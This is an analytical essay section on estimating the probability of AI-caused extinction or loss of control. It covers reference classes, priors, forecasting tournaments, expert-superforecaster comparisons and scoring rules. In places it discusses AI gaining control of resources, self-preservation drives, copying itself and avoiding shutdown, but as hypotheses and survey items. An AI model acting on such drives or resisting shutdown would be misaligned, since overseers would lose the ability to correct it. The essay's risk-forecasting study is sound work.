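The method of averaging made the largest difference. Across the classes, the ordinary average probability of extinction within 50 years is 3.75%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the n estimates together and takes the nth root, is 0.03%. The geometric mean is much lower because very small estimates pull it down sharply. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5% and their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

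These classes are closer to rival hypotheses about what AI resembles than to several people's answers to the same question, which forecasters often combine with a geometric mean. By the laws of probability, rival hypotheses should be combined with an arithmetic mean, with each class weighted by the chance that it is the right comparison, so a tiny probability from asteroids can't cancel a large one from species. The higher end of Freitas-Groff's range of averages therefore seems the better summary, if one accepts his weights.

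The study also contains some numerical errors. For existing AI systems, the geometric mean of the extinction estimates is 0.139%, although the highest estimate is 0.104%. The average AI share of the economy is 30.5%, although the lowest estimate is 34.3%. The average for species is 6.7% in the summary but 8.2% in the detailed results. Correcting these errors would hardly change the broad range, but the exact figures are unreliable.

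Freitas-Groff thought his most distinctive result was how much more probable he found AI gaining control than human extinction. The gap arises because, in his data, agents often lose resources to a more powerful agent but much more rarely die out because of it. People use about half of the world's land, and monitored wildlife populations have fallen by 69% on average since 1970, yet most of those species still exist. Similarly, humans have not died out, though corporations hold more than half of the world's assets and nearly everyone is a citizen of some state.

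The comparison with corporations and states probably understates the risk from AI. Corporations and states would collapse without the people who make them up, and those people can vote, strike or resign. An AI that could run factories and power stations by itself would not depend on people in this way. But as Freitas-Groff noted in a discussion of the study, people would keep their autonomy if they decided what the AI did with the resources it controlled.

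### Why the species class gives the highest figures

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so any estimate above zero from past inventions must come from an assumption. The species class counts extinctions of other species, of which there have been many. About half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached them, as did about two-thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species). The 67% in the table comes from the figure for genera.

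Freitas-Groff adjusted those figures to account for what a typical intelligent newcomer does. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knew the other seven had never driven another species to extinction. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

The same mass extinction yields 50%, 6.25% or 0.11%, depending on which animals count as intelligent newcomers. The choice reflects a view about what made humans dangerous, and counting apes can't show whether that view is right. Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If AI will be to people as chimpanzees are to mice, the low figures are appropriate. But if humans became dangerous because they could build on one another's knowledge, cooperate in large numbers and reshape the land,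 and AI will be able to do these things better, the record of the other apes is irrelevant.

The probability also depends on which species are counted as the victims. Large animals were vulnerable because they bred slowly and were worth hunting. For mammals of all sizes, Freitas-Groff projected from their current status that 16% of species would be extinct within 100 years. For island birds, each predatory mammal that people introduced raised a species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it at all. People are more like the birds than the mammoths in one respect, since an AI would have no reason to eat them. But people would also be the only species able to switch the AI off or build a rival to it, and mammoths posed no comparable threat to humans.

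A reader of the study suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species that lived before or alongside our own. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of perhaps one of about 18 such species, the Neanderthals, or around 6%. He left this figure out because the causes were too unclear and several of those species disappeared partly by interbreeding.

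Even a small weight on humans' effect on large animals as a reference class produces a substantial risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that this is the right comparison gets a 5% chance of extinction from it alone. Someone who gives it a 0.1% chance gets 0.05%. Freitas-Groff concludes more generally that the more people rely on humans' effect on other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

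### Many threatening inventions and no extinction

Suppose people have made n inventions that could have seemed able to cause extinction, and none did. The observed rate is 0%, but n good outcomes can't show that the true rate is zero. To estimate the true rate, a forecaster needs a prior, which is her view of the rate before seeing the record, and she then updates it on the record.

One convenient kind of prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution. It works as though she had already seen a extinctions and b harmless inventions. After n more harmless inventions, her estimate for the next one is

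a / (a + b + n).

Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1). Another common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. It gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2). With either prior, the estimate for the first threatening invention would be 50%.

He counted inventions from a historical list in three ways. First, he counted every invention for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe, and his result implies that he found 81. Second, he grouped these into distinct categories, which leaves 9. Third, he worked out the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which leaves about 7. The table shows what each count implies and adds a third prior that starts at 1% instead of 50%.

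| Prior | 7 inventions | 9 inventions | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.25% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| Starting at 1%, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.012% |

All nine figures are based on the same history, in which humanity did not die out, yet the highest is about 900 times the lowest. A forecaster who counts the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as two inventions gets a lower risk estimate than one who counts them as one, although the two forecasters agree about everything that happened.

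The starting point is just as hard to defend. Before looking at any inventions, someone might reasonably think it very unlikely that one would kill everybody, because people live in so many places and have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff accepted that his prior ignored this, and suggested treating the result as roughly an upper limit. But a prior that starts at 1% is no more objective, since its results are small mainly because the starting number is small.

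He also asked how high the true rate could be before the record became very surprising. If each of nine categories had a 40% chance of causing extinction, people would still survive all nine about 1% of the time, since 0.6⁹ is about 0.01. With 81 inventions, the corresponding rate is 5.5%. A record of only a few inventions therefore rules out very little. (All this sets aside the dispute over whether survivors see a biased record.)

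The calculation also assumes that every invention had the same chance of killing everyone. If most of the 81 could never have done so, their harmlessness is weak evidence about one that could. The problem would get worse if someone counted each new AI model that had worried its developers as another harmless invention. The estimate would then fall with every such release, even if nobody had learned anything about what a much more capable model would do.

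### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called disputes like these reference class tennis, and in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he showed how easily he could take part. He would put self-improving AI in the class of huge changes in how optimization works, along with the beginning of life and the beginning of human design as distinct from evolution. From that class he would conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

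Yudkowsky then explained why he didn't trust this move, even when he made it himself. If an AI suddenly improved itself far beyond human ability, people would afterwards compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up instead, they would compare it to the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would compare it to the biblical prophecies of Daniel. Every outcome has a class that fits it, and people can tell which class was right only when it is too late to use it for a forecast. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be vague.

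Hanson, who had asked for the track record of abstractions such as "intelligence", also wanted anyone who forecasts with such a word to say what detail it leaves out and why leaving it out is reasonable. Yudkowsky similarly wanted both sides to list the past events without their labels and see how much they implied about the new one. He thought that without the label "singularity", the growth of brains, farming and industry would imply very little about a machine that redesigns itself.

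Hanson's proposal makes Yudkowsky's position harder to defend, because nobody has a record of successfully forecasting self-improving machines. Yudkowsky's proposal is a problem for Hanson, who relies on three or four dissimilar events that hardly make a pattern. One reader of the exchange called Hanson's growth figures numerology and saw no physical reason for the pattern to continue.

They soon had the same dispute about contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why not instead extend a trend in which such contacts became more peaceful as technology advanced. He suspected that people in these cases decide what they expect and then look for a class that fits.

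Another reader compared the problem to a program that recognises faces. If a new photograph falls in the middle of a large group of pictures of Jack, the program can safely answer "Jack". If the photograph is equally far from the pictures of Susan, Laura and Katherine, the program shouldn't pick one, and its owner should collect more pictures or use another method. AI seems to be like the second photograph, because it is some distance from several reference classes and isn't in the middle of any of them.

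Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates shows roughly what is reasonable. Anyone who argues for a very high or very low probability also has to reveal which comparison they rely on. This last point is the most convincing, because knowing the comparison helps opponents see where they disagree, even if neither persuades the other.

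### Choosing between the classes

A record of earlier theses is a good guide to the next one because similar causes affect them all, there are enough cases, and nobody chose the reference class to get a particular answer. These are also good criteria for comparing the reference classes people propose for AI.

The first two often conflict. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 essay that reviews the tennis dispute, gives an example from Christiano. Someone forecasting a future war can use all past wars, a large class that may miss what is special about this one, or only wars between nuclear powers, which resemble it more closely but are too few to estimate a rate well.

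| Class | Do similar causes operate? | Are there enough cases? | Did anyone choose it without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies | For accidents and misuse, yes; for a system that resists correction, probably not | Dozens, but no extinctions | No |
| More capable species | Only if greater capability is enough to gain control | Many victims, but only one newcomer like humans | No |
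| Hard engineering | For faults that nobody can repair afterwards, yes | Hundreds, with very different failure rates | No, Yudkowsky and Soares picked hard problems |
| Corporations and states | Partly, but they depend on people | Many, though none could manage without people | No |
| Jumps in growth | Unclear | Three or four | Partly; Hanson proposed it long before today's AI |
| Failed prophecies | For the beliefs, perhaps; for the machines, no | Very many | No |

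The second column supports pessimism less than the number of extinct animals suggests. Humans caused all of the extinctions behind the highest figures, so they are all results of one event. Similarly, a single plane crash that kills a hundred passengers can't show how often planes crash.

Nobody can fully meet the last criterion, because everyone who proposes a class for AI already knows how its members turned out. One partial remedy is to include cases whatever their outcome, as AI Impacts did. Another is to include some classes one considers weak because other people might disagree, as Freitas-Groff did. Two opponents could also agree on what qualifies a case before either looks for any.

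The first criterion, that similar causes operate, is the hardest to apply because it requires a claim about mechanism. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that a proper outside view requires knowing the causal structure of the system. An optimist who groups AI with aircraft and boilers must assume that engineers will notice AI's faults and be able to correct them, while a pessimist who groups it with *Homo sapiens* must assume that a more capable agent will take what it wants without regard for those already there. Each assumes much of what the other denies. Yudkowsky said the argument about aliens was really a conflict between two inside views, and the same seems true here.

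Every outside view assumes that past cases resemble the new one in the ways that matter. Forecasting when a student will finish a thesis from how long earlier ones took, for example, assumes that students put off work for much the same reasons every year. Nobody disputes that, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the record of earlier theses. With AI, people dispute the assumption more than the record, and a forecast from a base rate can't be more certain than the claim that the base rate applies.

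Past cases can still help test parts of a model. Freitas-Groff points out that the instrumental-goals argument is about intelligent agents in general, so it should apply to animals and institutions as well as machines. Humans, states and companies have gathered resources on a huge scale, as the argument implies, but apes and dolphins haven't, despite being cleverer than most animals. A pessimist can reasonably answer that apes and dolphins can't make long plans, but this narrows the argument to agents that can.

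### The claim that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They treat similarity to past events as a matter of degree. A coin toss is very like earlier tosses. An insurer can put a driver in several reasonable classes, and the estimates might differ by 20%, which is good enough to set a price. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like past events than even these political events are.

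Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject three proposed classes: animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties. They accept probability estimates for large asteroid impacts because scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate. No comparable theory exists for AI. Without a class or a theory, they argue, a probability is only a guess, and a forecaster's success on other questions can't show that her guess about AI is any better.

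Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the reference classes provide little information about loss of control, which is why so much depends on the assumptions behind each class. But they seem to go too far in saying that the classes provide none. The history of humans and other animals shows that a more capable agent can destroy others without hating them, and the history of technology shows that people often correct dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that past breakthroughs and disasters can give qualitative insights.

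A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay. They also listed reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the danger, but treated reasons why forecasters might underestimate it as outside their scope, because they think whoever wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify it. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is, and an optimist who says that AI will almost certainly be safe needs evidence too.

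Another reader noted that even an estimate from a perfect reference class could mislead if it included people's efforts to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it. An estimate that included their success would be low, but that wouldn't mean nobody needed to try. Forecasters can leave the human response out of an estimate for asteroids but not for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so nobody can say what the risk would be if people did nothing.

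Defenders of rough probabilities reply that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that words are even less precise than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports the second point. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, and cited it to show how differently people interpret the same figure. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might have assumed she agreed with them.

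Whether a rough probability is good enough also depends on the decision. Suppose the risk lies in Freitas-Groff's range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and a safety programme that costs $10 billion would remove a tenth of it. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average at a risk of 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $125,000 per life. At a risk of 1 in 6, it would cost about $75 per life. US regulators typically value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the programme would be worth its price anywhere in the range.

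If a long halt to AI development cost $10 trillion and removed half of the risk, it would cost about $15,000 per life saved at the high end of the risk estimates and $25 million at the low end. Regulators would normally pay far more than the first figure but less than the second. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The safety programme nearly meets that standard, but the halt doesn't, and the reference classes leave the risk too uncertain to show whether the halt would be worth the cost.

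## Tests of which forecasters and methods do better

The reference classes leave the risk very uncertain, so some researchers have asked whose forecasts deserve trust. Superforecasters have good records on short-range questions and usually start from base rates, while AI experts know more about how the systems work. If one group predicted AI developments clearly better than the other, that would be some reason to trust its estimate of the danger too. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the two groups several times since 2022.

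### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, on topics ranging from AI test scores within two years to human extinction by 2100, and discussed their answers in four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

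Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. In a few tests, for example on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it had worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will forecast.

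The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

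*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes some of the written explanations participants gave for their forecasts. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model of what would happen after someone built powerful AI.

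The discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, since impartial people's forecasts usually move closer together as they share what they know. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon face embarrassment for being wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

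The pessimists' model may also explain the difference between short- and long-range forecasts. Someone who accepts it expects no catastrophe until AI can overpower people, so she should make moderate forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century. The model can't explain why worried participants misjudged the others, because that was a mistake about people's opinions rather than AI.

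### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Their article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The organisers recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI was very unlikely and 11 who thought it was a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants, who were all domain experts. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the results can't show how common either view is.

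The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had little to do with the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

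Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed so much. Definitions may explain a little of the disagreement. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that left the world, for at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It would not count a future in which AI held all power over billions of living people, though Carlsmith probably would. One reader of the results shared much of the concerned group's outlook but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

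Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to shrink the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

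An invented example shows why answering one question may do little to close a gap between forecasters. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks METR has a 75% chance of finding such abilities, and would move to 24% if it did and 8% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 1%, gives the finding a 25% chance, and would move to 2.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. A positive finding would raise both estimates but widen the gap from 19 points to 21.5, while a negative one would narrow it to 7.5. If the chance of a positive finding is 50%, the expected gap is 14.5 points. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about what METR will find. If they agreed on the odds, it would stay at 19 points, because each person's present estimate is the average, weighted by those odds, of the two estimates they might move to.

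The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy mattered little to either group. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of a sort, but it did not show AI seeking power over people.

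Both groups did expect to be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new information, but it could also be conformity.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics and the concerned participants both reasoned from the past, but they started from different parts of it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

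The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, such as the pessimists' argument about training and goals. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. Nobody has tested which attitude leads to better forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues list as open questions whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more accurately than those who don't, and whether the same people trust such arguments on other subjects.

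The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods and for a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many of the sceptics therefore expected a slower danger that people would have more time to deal with, but were not optimistic that anyone can make AI safe, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

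Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its dangers. Field found a similar division, with two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch a system off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

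The clusters are loose, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held views from both sides. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both.

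The table compares the average answers of safety researchers and academics on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
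| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 |

The two groups differed only slightly on whether AI will want to preserve itself, but far more on whether people could still switch it off. Carlsmith's estimate depended on much the same issue.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the technical name for the instrumental-goals argument) or had only heard the name. The survey's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts. But the survey can't show that learning these concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about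 them.

The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. At most ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one AI safety fellowship, so a different group of safety researchers could easily have given different averages.

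### Who foresaw the progress of AI

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

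| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four tests are far from independent, since the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Someone who treats them as a single test should favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 2 or 4 to 1. If the tests were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to favour that view by about 65 to 1.

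The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other questions. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps experts expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field where progress was rapid.

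Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did not beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would still have given badly wrong forecasts of AI test scores. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

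People kept underestimating AI after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

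METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the spring of 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

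By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' expectations for AI had largely caught up with the experts'. Both groups rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 in the summer of 2025 to 7.89 in the spring of 2026, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

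In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Todd found that his own numbers were also too low, even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

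### From capabilities to safety

The superforecasters were slower to foresee what AI would be able to do, and they also gave lower estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a particular view of the long-term danger. These results give little support to the idea that the superforecasters underestimated the danger for the same reason they were slow to foresee AI progress. But the accuracy measure covered all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons, so there could still be a link between foreseeing AI progress in particular and worrying about it.

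There are reasons to expect only a weak link between forecasting AI test scores well and judging well whether AI can be made safe. Test scores change every few months and often follow a trend, so people can check their forecasts and improve. Whether AI is safe depends on what goals training produces and whether people could correct a powerful system, and nobody gets regular feedback about either. Someone could therefore predict test scores accurately without being able to tell whether a system that passed the tests would turn on its developers.

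The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed almost entirely about what would happen once highly capable AI existed, rather than about whether it would be built. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 someone would build AI better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. Dividing each group's final probability of catastrophe by these figures gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, though medians don't divide exactly.

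The sceptics' low estimates of AI risk rested partly on the belief that the world changes slowly. They expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI that determines the future. AI has advanced faster than superforecasters predicted, which gives the sceptics some reason to doubt that belief and raise their estimates, though the test scores don't show by how much.

Experts' estimates remained fairly low in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute had asked in late spring, before the attack on Hugging Face, about a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%, which was for extinction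 and covered a much longer period.

The institute now also collects such forecasts from AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, they were significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. One such question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe if someone builds a powerful system. Researchers don't yet know how much the skill of AI models or human superforecasters declines on questions unlike those they became known for answering well.

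More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. Accuracy over that span would be somewhat better evidence than accuracy over two or three years.

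### Why a good record can hide exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show which estimate of existential risk to trust. They have doubts about reference classes, and they also argue mathematically that ordinary scoring can't identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

Two common scores for forecasts are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million, and it doesn't happen. She has overestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000, but her Brier penalty is only 0.0001 and her logarithmic penalty only about 0.01.

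Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

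The calculation has three parts:

1. G's answers are wrong only when the true probability is below 1%, which is one question in a hundred.
2. On those questions F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Over all questions it is a hundred times smaller, or about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
3. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions varies by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only if this is much smaller than the advantage itself.

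Detecting a habit of overestimating rare events takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect it.

This conclusion is too strong, because the numbers depend on how the test is set up. F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. By the same kind of calculation, roughly 100,000 questions would then be needed under either score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Counting how many events happen is an even simpler check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has probably overestimated them, because there would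 be only about a 5% chance of seeing none if she were right.

Researchers could find out which forecasters overestimate the chance of familiar kinds of rare events, such as bank failures or coups, by asking them many questions about such events. They can't do this for human extinction, and someone with good judgement about coups may still have poor judgement about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works mainly because extinction is so unlike anything else people forecast, which was their original point about reference classes.

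They also suggest that scoring encourages people to report high risks. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who gives it too high a chance loses very little. They think an uncertain forecaster will therefore choose a number near the top of her range. In a note, though, they say more exactly that the score rewards her for reporting the average of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The average is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure but isn't an exaggeration, because it is her probability once she has taken both possibilities into account.

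Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who does use estimates of existential risk from AI should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than domain experts. The institute's 2025 check weakens that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting AI in general. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and calls it extremely valuable, because people can check the answers to its questions about test scores and the economy.

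## When a detailed model should override a base rate

Neither the forecasters' track records nor the reference classes show which estimate of AI risk to trust, so a forecaster who starts with a base rate and then hears the pessimists' model has to decide for herself how much to change her estimate.

Sometimes an argument about the particular case shouldn't change a forecast at all. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a student who plans to finish an assignment eight days before the deadline. The student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The forecaster predicts that the student will finish this one a day early, and offers a bet when the student starts to explain why this time will be different.

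The forecaster can ignore the explanation if she selected the old assignments by the same criterion as the new one, because the new assignment is then like another draw from the same set. The student's past plans are also on record and were wrong every time, so the forecaster has evidence about the inside view as well as the base rate.

Nobody has such a record for AI. The warning about the ozone layer shows that an argument about causes can be right before anyone sees the harm, but nobody has counted how often such arguments are right. So the forecaster can't dismiss the pessimists' model as she would the student's excuses, but she still has to decide how much to believe it.

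### Reasoning about causes without precedent

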